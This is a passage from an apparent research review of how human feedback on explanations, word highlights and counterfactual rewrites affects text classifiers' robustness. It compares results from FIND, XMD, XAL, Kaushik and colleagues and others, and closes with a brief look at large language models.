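Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to judge parts of the model instead of single predictions. They used small convolutional networks, each with 30 learned features that respond to short phrases. For each feature, software drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for stronger activation. Ten crowd workers then chose the label that fitted the cloud, or said it could be either.

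The network's final layer gives each feature a weight for each label. If the workers' majority answer differed from the label that the feature supported, the researchers switched the feature off. In their notation, the label probabilities are

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

where f contains the values of the 30 features, W contains their weights and b is a constant for each label. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of Q, which is 1 for an active feature and 0 for a disabled one. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, so the network had to manage with the remaining features.

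The first experiment tested whether people could judge the word clouds at all, using a sentiment classifier trained on only 500 Yelp reviews. Switching off the ten features that workers rated highest lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten they rated lowest raised it slightly, to 0.743, so the ratings gave some indication of which features were useful.

This did not hold for a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. Its score barely changed without the ten highest-rated features, but fell from 0.799 to 0.785 without the middle ten. The researchers suspect that their word clouds described those features poorly.

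They next tested the method under distribution shift, with two classifiers that each had different outside data. The scores are averages over three networks.

| Macro F1 | Before | After crowd feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (in-domain) | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religious web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Amazon clothing reviews (in-domain) | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Amazon music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
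| Mixed Amazon reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The first classifier again distinguished Christianity from atheism, and many of its features for atheism responded to names such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Based on workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The network then lost 2.5 points on newsgroup posts and gained 6.8 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected, as expected if it had stopped using a spurious cue. The experiment did not test switching off 14 randomly chosen features, but the Yelp result suggests that this would have done worse.

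The clothing classifier had no such obvious fault. One of its six disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive clothing reviews because parents mention a happy child. Disabling all six raised scores on music and mixed reviews by less than one point. The gains were statistically significant in the researchers' test, but few users would notice them.

### When the fault is mixed with real evidence

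Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used the method to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One labeled the subjects of short biographies as surgeons or nurses, and the other detected abusive tweets. The researchers measured bias by adding up how far the error rates on texts mentioning men and on texts mentioning women differed from the overall rate, so zero would mean equal error rates for both groups.

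| | Before | After crowd feedback | After one strict annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: gap in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: gap in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Tweets: gap in false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Tweets: gap in false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Tweets: macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

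Crowd feedback made the biography classifier much fairer with little loss in performance, but it increased the bias of the tweet classifier. Many of the tweet classifier's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably judged the word clouds for these features to be abusive, so the features stayed active. A single annotator then switched off every feature whose cloud contained prominent gendered words, even if it also detected abuse. This reduced the bias but lowered macro F1 by four points.

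The later survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describes FIND as more effective against gender bias in abuse detection than against the shift between products, but this is true only of the strict annotator's version. The workers had judged the word clouds sensibly, but they could only keep or reject a whole feature, which contained both the fault and useful evidence.

### A debugging tool with simulated users

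In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) built a web interface for correcting a model's explanations and retraining the model. It displays the model's attributions for a text, and a user can click on a word to raise or lower its importance. The user can also pick a word from a list for the entire task to correct it in every text that contains it. The software sets the target attribution to 1 for words the user adds and 0 for words the user removes, then retrains the model with explanation regularisation.

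No person used the interface in the accuracy experiments. For sentiment, the researchers trained BigBird using existing marks on film-review snippets from SST in place of a user's corrections. The setup closely resembles the earlier experiments of Joshi and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both.

| Accuracy (%) | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
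| Labels only | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Simulated feedback, squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Simulated feedback, absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The largest gain in these results is 12.5 points, or 15% of the starting accuracy, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 18%. The gain is measured from a baseline of 82.0% on long film reviews, which may have come from an unlucky run. Joshi and colleagues' similar baseline had a much higher average and varied widely between runs. Lee and colleagues don't report the variation between their runs, so readers can't tell whether the low baseline was due to chance.

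For hate speech, the simulated user removed the names of social groups from the list for the whole task. The classifier learned from posts on the Stormfront forum, and the researchers tested six versions of the penalty on three outside datasets. Accuracy rose in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell in eight, and no version improved accuracy on all three datasets. On posts from Gab, accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 67.9%, compared with 64.5% for labels alone.

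These experiments show what the update does when a simulated user supplies a complete and consistent set of corrections. Real users make fewer corrections, and they can get bored or overlook words. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people also usually concentrate on the few words that surprise them most and are poor at adjusting scores by the right amount.

In a timing test of the interface, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to correct the model's attributions and about 110 seconds to mark words from scratch. The researchers used these times only to estimate how many texts people could mark in a given period. The time saved would be valuable if the marks were equally good, but the researchers did not train a model on the students' marks. The students may have worked faster because they accepted whatever the model had highlighted.

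### Does seeing the explanation help?

People can give feedback on words without seeing an explanation, as they do when they highlight evidence. In a method Settles proposed in 2011, software chooses words and people mark which label each word indicates. An explanation could improve such feedback by drawing attention to words that nobody would think of, such as the name of a frequent poster. It could also make feedback worse if people accept the explanation too readily, a tendency known as anchoring.

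A direct test would have two groups give the same kind of feedback on the same texts for the same length of time, with only one group seeing the attributions. Comparing the two updated models on outside data would show how much seeing the attributions helped. None of the studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues includes this comparison.

Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested a naive Bayes classifier that displayed the reasons for its predictions. Participants could add or remove words and change a word's importance by adjusting a bar chart. The researchers compared the resulting F1 score with the score other participants achieved by labelling texts for the same length of time. This is a fair test of the whole system, but it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the more powerful form of feedback, because the two groups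 differed both in what they saw and in what they could change.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that, in a study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, explanations of a poor model lowered participants' trust and frustrated them, particularly when they had no way to respond. Being able to give feedback restored some of the trust. Participants who could only confirm or correct labels described their feedback as inadequate. Feedback brought only minor improvements when the model was already reasonably good. Some participants expected the model to improve whether or not they had given any feedback.

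Another 2020 study, by Honeycutt and colleagues, found that giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the model improved. Because of such results, the survey recommends getting corrections from developers or subject experts rather than the system's users where possible.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest test of anchoring, though it used census data rather than text. Crowd workers read profiles of people and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000. A logistic regression model chose the profiles it was least certain about and retrained after every answer. The workers were split into three groups of 12. One group only gave labels, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most important features. Everyone labelled 20 profiles for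 a model that had just started training and 20 for one already trained on about 200 labels.

| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in model accuracy, early model (points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Gain in model accuracy, later model (points) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| People's answers that were correct, early model (%) | 66.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| People's answers that were correct, later model (%) | 54.2 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
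| Agreement with the model, early model (%) | 55.0 | 58.3 | 62.9 |
| Agreement with the model, later model (%) | 47.9 | 55.8 | 60.0 |

The model improved by about the same amount in all three groups. People who saw explanations agreed with the model most often, but their answers were no more accurate overall. The effect of explanations depended on how well people knew the task. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing an explanation helped people who had done well in practice rounds give better labels, but made those who had done poorly more likely to accept wrong predictions.

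With 12 people per group, dividing them by skill leaves about six on each side, so these differences are suggestive at best. The null result on model accuracy is also weak evidence, because a study this small could miss a useful gain. Participants could rate explanations and comment on them, but the researchers updated the model using only the labels. The study therefore does not show whether correcting explanations improves a model, since it tests only whether seeing them improves people's labels.

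The ratings might have been useful, since participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. Explanations also helped people judge how far the model had progressed. On a five-point scale, the group that saw explanations gave the early model an average trust score of 2.42 and the much more accurate later model 2.99. The labels-only group gave them 3.14 and 3.00.

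Anchoring could do more harm when people correct attributions. Someone unsure whether a highlighted word matters may leave the highlight in place because the model put it there, and retraining then strengthens the model's reliance on that word. Experts would be less vulnerable if the result for skilled participants carries over to text, but none of these studies tested that.

### Faults that nobody suspects

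Feedback on an explanation can only be as good as the explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a fault they have not been warned about. They trained image classifiers on data with a planted cue, such as a text tag that appeared only with one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

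In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about the possible spurious cues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: attributions over the image, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts such as stripes, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

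| Median rating | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The researchers' conclusion that the explanations were ineffective may be slightly too harsh, because attributions raised some doubt, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But a neutral rating would hardly stop a developer from releasing the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts rated the faulty model below 3, and this method requires someone to name the suspicious concept first.

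Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions can make a sound model look faulty. They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the planted tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. On dog photographs with a tag, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the sound model, which ignored it. Anyone correcting the sound model's maps would be trying to repair a fault that did not exist.

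They advise starting with a suspected cue. If the cue is visible, developers can take examples that contain it and inspect the attributions for the label it is supposed to favour. This worked fairly well for tags and stripes but poorly for a blurred background, which has no clear outline for an attribution map to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes scoring very different kinds of explanation on the same scale. A good score would mean that an explanation contains information about the fault, but a person would still have to notice it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found cases in which attributions for out-of-domain images looked much like those of a model trained on such images, so inspecting them by eye could also mislead people.

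These experiments used images. Text may be easier in one respect, because people can read a suspicious word, but they still need to know what it means in the data. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined a classifier that distinguishes newsgroup posts about cryptography from posts about electronics. For one post, the explanation consistently picked out "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so those two words probably indicate who wrote the post. They are the same kind of artefact that Ribeiro's crowd workers deleted, and here even researchers looking for bad explanations accepted them.

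### Faults that affect few texts

A user may also never see the explanation that would reveal the fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier evaluations for showing people only examples that contain the fault, or for planting it in every example. Developers looking for an unknown fault can't select examples this way.

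Researchers can measure whether explanations are useful for debugging in four ways. They can ask people to identify the wrong reason behind a model's predictions and say whether they trust the model, or to choose the better of two models. They can also measure how much a model improves after people correct it, or count how many deliberately corrupted training examples people find. *FIND* measured improvement after correction, which is the most relevant measure for feature feedback. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes this measure in terms of decision theory. The developer's action is to choose a debugged model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on test data. An explanation is valuable only if it helps the developer choose a more accurate model.

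Idahl and colleagues recommend making such tests realistic by planting faults that could occur naturally. An earlier experiment had inserted the word "text" at random places in positive film snippets and "video" in negative ones. Readers could notice these ungrammatical additions without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead took SST and removed all negative snippets that contained "movie". Every remaining sentence was genuine, but "movie" now always came with a positive label. BERT trained on these data correctly classified only 47.5% of test snippets containing "movie", no better than guessing.

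The fault is easy to see in a snippet such as "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", where the attributions also highlight the last word. But fewer than 3.3% of the snippets contain that word. Someone who inspects ten random snippets has at most a 29% chance of seeing one that does (1 − 0.967¹⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to inspect about 90, which would take an hour and a half at the 60 seconds per text that Lee and colleagues measured.

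Choosing the texts more cleverly helps with some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues set each word's importance to the square root of its total absolute attribution over all texts. Their software selects texts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most importance from words not yet covered. If two words have the same attribution wherever they occur, but one occurs in 100 times as many texts, the more common word gets ten times the importance. With room for only ten texts, the software will therefore tend to show common cues such as newsgroup headers before a rare one such as "movie".

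The word list in *XMD*, by contrast, can put rare words at the top, because it ranks each word by its average attribution over only the texts that contain it. "Movie" might well appear on the list, but so might many words that occur once or twice and score highly by chance. Users would have to check a longer list and still recognise that an ordinary word like "movie" should not decide whether a review is positive.

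## How many highlights are needed, and would labels or rewrites be better?

Highlighting a few hundred texts has helped sentiment classifiers about as much as highlighting thousands, though the scores vary too much to show the minimum needed. There is only weak evidence that highlighting is a better use of time than labeling more texts. Rewriting texts to flip their labels takes longer than highlighting. It has worked well for reviews, but for natural language inference it did no better than collecting the same number of ordinary examples.

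### Highlights on a quarter of the reviews

Katakkar and colleagues repeated their classify-and-extract experiment with highlights on only some of the 1,200 training reviews. All the reviews kept their labels.

| Accuracy (%) by share highlighted | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Amazon | 78.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| BERT, tweets | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
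| BERT, Yelp | 86.8 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| BERT, mean of five outside sets | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| ELECTRA, Amazon | 72.8 | 79.0 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| ELECTRA, tweets | 67.5 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 72.5 |
| ELECTRA, Yelp | 79.0 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| ELECTRA, mean of five outside sets | 76.8 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.1 |

The first 300 highlighted reviews bring nearly all of the average gain. The researchers write that with 300, both models gain about 6% on both Amazon and Yelp, but BERT's accuracy on Yelp rises only from 86.8% to 86.9%. The other three gains are between 5.5 and 7.2 points.

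Oddly, a model learned no more from 1,200 highlighted reviews than from 300. Perhaps 300 are enough, since they contain some 2,500 highlighted passages. But the gain may come from something that changes as soon as any text has highlights, such as the added tagging task or the stopping rule that depends on it. In the inference experiment, ELECTRA's loss was about the same at every share, which suggested the same two causes.

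Some of these differences are hard to explain by chance. In Welch tests on the published figures, BERT on the tweets and ELECTRA on Amazon did significantly better with a quarter of the highlights than with all of them, while ELECTRA on the rewritten film reviews did significantly better with all of them. The other seven comparisons could be chance. The untuned settings that Katakkar and colleagues suspect may have contributed, since the number of highlights could change the balance between the two training losses.

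### Five per cent beat fifteen

Joshi and colleagues used highlights on 5%, 15% or 50% of SST's training snippets (about 350, 1,000 or 3,500 texts). They trained the model's input-times-gradient scores to match the highlights, using absolute error as the loss.

They also compared five ways of choosing the snippets, one of which was random. Two others took the snippets on which a labels-only model was least or most confident of the correct label. The last two averaged the highest attributions in each snippet and took the snippets with the lowest or highest averages. A low average means that no word strongly influences the model's prediction, so a highlight might add new information.

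| Share highlighted | Long film reviews, random choice | Long film reviews, low attributions | Mean of three outside sets, random choice | Mean of three outside sets, low attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 92.4 ± 2.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| 15% | 86.2 ± 2.9 | 95.3 ± 1.3 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| 50% | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
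| 100% | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Random highlights appear to help at 5%, do harm at 15%, make no difference at 50% and help most at 100%. Their true effect is unlikely to follow this pattern, because if 1,000 highlighted snippets misled the model, 6,900 should mislead it more.

Noise is the simpler explanation, and it can be large. Highlighting the half of the snippets on which the model was least confident gave an average of 78.8% on Amazon, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Two ordinary runs at 90.8% and one failed run at 54.9% would give this mean and standard deviation.

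The make-up of the training batches is another possible cause. Joshi and colleagues ensured that at least a third of the texts in every batch had highlights. When only 5% of the snippets have them, the model trains on the label of each highlighted snippet more than nine times as often as on the label of each unhighlighted one. Choosing which snippets to highlight therefore also changed which labels the model trained on most. A run with the same batches but no explanation loss would have shown how much this mattered.

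Choosing snippets with low attributions beat random choice on all three outside sets at every budget, so the rule is worth testing again. But a developer with only in-domain data would not have picked it, because on SST's development set random choice scored higher at the 5% budget (93.6% against 92.6%) and other rules came first at 15% and 50%. On the functional tests, training with a partial set of highlights never beat training with none.

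### What half an hour of highlighting buys

Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on 200 SST snippets to compare highlights with labels. Labeling took 141 seconds on average, highlighting took 110 seconds when the worker already had the label, and doing both took 263 seconds.

More than two minutes is a long time to decide whether a short snippet is positive. The researchers paid 25 cents per label, or about $6.40 an hour at that speed, yet they state that everyone earned at least $16 an hour. The recorded times may therefore include breaks or time spent reading instructions, which would make even the ratios between the tasks uncertain.

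The researchers then started from 1,000 labelled snippets and calculated how much more annotators could do in a given time. In half an hour, annotators could label 13 more snippets, highlight 16 of the original 1,000, or label and highlight 7 new ones. In 24 hours, they could do 615, 783 or 328 respectively. From the results on outside reviews, the researchers conclude that 30 minutes of highlighting achieves about as much as 24 hours of either alternative, and they recommend highlighting when little annotation time is available.

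Their contrast-set results show how little this comparison can bear:

| Contrast consistency (%), by extra time | Labels | Highlights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 |
| 10 minutes | 68.2 ± 10.2 | 73.8 ± 2.4 | 65.0 ± 3.4 |
| 30 minutes | 68.7 ± 9.2 | 72.2 ± 4.4 | 65.2 ± 16.9 |
| 5 hours | 71.6 ± 3.0 | 72.4 ± 4.6 | 74.5 ± 5.0 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 ± 8.8 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 70.7 ± 11.9 |
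| 48 hours | 77.1 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 78.7 ± 1.1 |

Half an hour of highlighting matches a day of labelling here, but only because neither makes the results better or worse. The spread in the results is also far larger than any effect one could expect from 16 highlighted snippets.

The paper's text contradicts this table. According to the text, highlighting lowered performance at every budget below 48 hours and then raised it significantly. That pattern appears in the labels column, so the researchers probably named the wrong method. The 48-hour result for highlights can't be right either. In that time 1,556 snippets could be highlighted, but there were only 1,000 to highlight, and the printed figures repeat those for 24 hours.

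Adding two snippets with labels and highlights to the original 1,000 lowered consistency by nearly seven points. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation than the one Joshi and colleagues suggest, which is that new annotators worked differently from the original ones. Two snippets could hardly have such an effect, and the added texts appear to have come from SST with their existing annotations. Variation between runs would also explain why 13 extra labels did better than 1,229 on the functional tests.

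In the 48-hour row, labels alone and labels with highlights ended up within two points of each other, although the first covered 1,229 new snippets and the second only 657. By this rough comparison, a snippet with both was worth about two labelled ones and took about twice as long to annotate. Highlights take little extra time only when the snippets are already labelled.

### One list instead of thousands of marks

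At 110 seconds each, highlighting all of SST's training snippets would take about 210 hours. Joshi and colleagues merged existing sentiment lexicons into a task-level rationale, a single word list applied to every snippet. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, this list did as well on reviews from outside SST as highlights made for each snippet.

Other versions gave similar results. When the researchers guided attention with absolute error, individual marks were 0.8 points better on average over the three outside sets. With the Huber loss, they were 0.2 points better for attention and 1.4 points worse for input-times-gradient. Three runs per version are too few to establish differences this small.

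The list's two-point lead in contrast consistency is less secure than it looks, because some entries in the published table are probably copying errors. The table gives the list a consistency of 83.47 ± 0.47 with both input-times-gradient and attention, and it repeats the list's accuracy on edited reviews, to the second decimal, for two different criteria. A smaller doubt is whether the comparison is fair, since 7% of the snippets contain no listed word. The researchers say they withheld the individual marks from those snippets too, but the scores they print for individual marks come from the experiment in which every snippet had them.

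A list is less suited to natural language inference, where the same phrase can support either label.

The choice of penalty also matters for lists of words to ignore. Joshi and colleagues trained on posts from Stormfront and marked the names of social groups as irrelevant. Unlike Liu and Avci, who penalised only the names, they marked all other words as relevant. With four of the five criteria they tried, differences in false-alarm rates between groups grew on all three test sets. The order loss reduced them, from 1.09 to 0.59 on posts from Gab, where accuracy also rose from 89.4% to 92.8%. This is probably because the other criteria push the attribution of every remaining word towards 1, even if it has little to do with abuse, while the order loss only requires those words to score higher than the names.

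### Rewriting a review to flip its label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to change the evidence instead of marking it. Workers edited each film review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For example, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Editing took about five minutes per review and about four minutes per sentence for natural language inference. The project cost $10,778.

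The toy calculation at the start of the report shows why such pairs should help. Suppose genre points to the correct label in 90% of the originals. A rewrite flips the label but keeps the genre, so genre is right in only 10% of the rewrites and in 50% of the combined set. Its weight, the logarithm of its odds of being right, is then ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Similarly, words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting sentiment in a support vector machine once the training set contained both versions.

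The next table compares two BERT models trained on the same number of reviews.

| Accuracy (%) | 3,400 originals | 1,700 originals and their rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews (in-domain) | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 |

With rewrites, BERT lost 1.7 points on test data from its training source and gained between 3.6 and 5.1 on the three outside sources. Katakkar and colleagues later conjectured that highlights involve the same trade-off. Rewrites also helped simpler models. Across five kinds of model and three outside sources, they did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

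The 1,700 rewrites took roughly 140 hours of work, though, while the same number of extra film reviews would often need no labelling work because reviewers give star ratings. Kaushik and colleagues had 19,000 labelled originals, but they don't report how models trained on all of them performed on outside sources. Rewrites may add less when there are that many originals. On original film reviews, at least, BERT trained on the 19,000 scored 93.2% with or without the rewrites.

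The researchers considered highlights easier to collect than rewrites but harder to use in neural networks. Rewrites helped BERT more consistently than highlights did with classify-and-extract, but the two experiments had different training sets and baselines.

### No advantage for natural language inference

The same project produced rewritten inference pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, on 1,700 original pairs and their rewrites, 8,300 pairs in total, and tested it on MNLI. For comparison, they also trained it on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and on the 1,700 originals alone.

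Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals improved results, but no more than the same number of ordinary pairs did. One reason may be that a minimally edited rewrite repeats most of the original text. The set with rewrites contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. On this test, RoBERTa trained with rewrites did worse than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Negation already predicts contradiction in SNLI, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the rewrites strengthened the link. The word counts of Kaushik and colleagues are consistent with this, since "no" is among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they edited a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

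Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues suggests that editing an example takes as long as writing a new one. If so, rewrites have no clear value as training data for this task. Huang and colleagues still recommend them for testing, and cite a figure of one to three minutes per example for contrast sets written by experts.

### A rewrite shows only one way to change the answer

Nitish Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for such results. In their example, a premise mentions two children eating a pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "eating something" to "drinking something". The word "two" appears in both versions, under opposite labels, so a model may learn to ignore it. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

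They analyse this in a linear model. Suppose that the evidence has two parts with strengths m₁ and m₂, where m₁² + m₂² = 1, and that there is a spurious cue of strength 1. Each feature equals its strength times the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares regression then gives these weights:

| Training data | First part of the evidence | Second part | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|---|
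| Originals only | m₁/3 | m₂/3 | 1/3 |
| Rewrites change both parts | m₁/2 | m₂/2 | 0 |
| Rewrites change only the first part | m₁/(1 + m₁²) | 0 | 0 |

Training on incomplete rewrites removes the model's reliance on the cue, but also on the second part of the evidence, because both stay the same while the label flips. Joshi and He measure the harm as the squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the ideal model in the middle row, on data where the cue is unrelated to the label. The weights above give an error of 1/6 for originals only and (1 − m₁²)/(2(1 + m₁²)) for incomplete rewrites. Incomplete rewriting therefore increases the error whenever m₁² is below 0.5. If m₁² is 0.25, for example, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The paper gives a higher threshold, about 0.77, which does not follow from its printed definitions but would make the problem more common.

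To test the idea on real text, the researchers sorted the rewritten SNLI pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Accuracy (%) by edit in the test pairs | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
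| Trained on ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Trained on replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Trained on inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Trained on replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it by 14 on negation. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because they cover many kinds of change. In a similar experiment on yes-or-no reading questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all the other types too, so the gains are not always limited to the type of edit used in training. On MNLI, accuracy rose as the researchers added more types of edit without enlarging the training set.

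This problem may be smaller for reviews. An annotator can flip a hypothesis's label by changing one word, but has to remove most of the praise from a long positive review before a negative label fits. Kaushik and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the edited passages from the training reviews. BERT then scored 49.2%, no better than guessing, so the edits had covered nearly all the evidence it could use. Highlights carry a similar risk because some penalties train a model to ignore any evidence the annotator didn't mark. But an annotator can mark both the verb and the number in a sentence, while a minimal rewrite usually changes only one of them.

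### Software in place of annotators

Edits that keep the label take the least work. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, call this semi-factual augmentation, and replacing words with synonyms is a common form. Nobody has to label the new text, but it provides less information about which words decide the label.

*AutoCAD* (2022) automates both highlighting and label-flipping. It uses the size of a model's gradients to pick out the evidence for a label, and a text generator then rewrites that evidence to fit another label. The paper reports consistent gains on out-of-distribution data, equal to or larger than those of earlier methods involving people. In principle, though, the system can repeat the model's mistakes. If a classifier relies on "horror", that word will have a large gradient, and the generator may change a review's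 genre but not its verdict. The new text would then have the wrong label, and training on it would strengthen the classifier's reliance on genre.

Software can also produce more varied rewrites than people told to change as little as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger edits, generating natural-sounding reviews that resemble the original but express the opposite sentiment. Training on these reviews improved sentiment classifiers both in-domain and out-of-domain, and in some settings worked better than training on human rewrites.

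People can guard against wrong labels by checking the generated texts, which should take less time than writing them. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) reports a user study in which participants labelled counterfactuals written by software. Adding these to the real training examples improved the model's recall. However, the researchers scored the model against each participant's own final labels, so the gain shows that the model learned that person's categories better, but not that it became better at classifying texts from another source.

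## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether human highlights help current large language models classify unfamiliar texts. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. The results for BERT, ELECTRA and BigBird can't replace one, because a stronger model may have fewer faults for highlights to correct, or different faults. The closest evidence is about two other kinds of feedback. Having people judge features inside a model, instead of words in a text, worked very well in one experiment on a small model. Having a model learn from explanations written as sentences has produced mixed results.

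### A prompt in place of a training set

A developer can now build a classifier by writing a prompt, such as "Does this review recommend the film?", and using the model's answer as the label. This takes few or no labelled texts, which removes one source of spurious features, although the model may have learned others during pretraining. The developer can also put advice in the prompt, such as to ignore the genre. This would be the task-level rationale that takes the least effort to write, but the model is not guaranteed to follow it.

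Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that prompted classifiers miss some of the robustness and performance that fine-tuning can bring. But fine-tuning on one dataset brings back the risk that the classifier relies on spurious features. Pretraining reduces this risk but does not remove it, according to earlier research that *Mind the instructions* (2023) reviews.

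Martin and Roger fine-tuned models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. This improved performance on new tasks in adjacent domains. But the models sometimes failed to follow prompts that asked a completely different question about texts from a training domain. For example, a model that had learned to sort film reviews by sentiment might keep doing so when asked to sort them by genre. Mixing in general instruction-following examples reduced such failures.

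Highlights are also harder to use in that case. A penalty can train a sentiment classifier to ignore "horror", but if the same model must also sort reviews by genre, that word becomes the best evidence in the text. The highlights would have to be specific to each task as well as each text, because a penalty applied regardless of task could improve performance on one task and reduce it on another.

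Attributions are harder to obtain too. Explanation regularisation needs gradients or attention weights, and developers who can use a model only through a company's online service usually get neither. Occlusion needs only output probabilities, but it takes an extra run for every word, so scoring 1,000 reviews of 600 words each would take about 600,000 runs. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, a word in the review can also affect the label through that reasoning, and scores computed at the last step may attribute this effect to the model's own sentences instead of the review. Even in BigBird, a much smaller model, penalising attention changed the attention weights but little else.

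### Judging features instead of words

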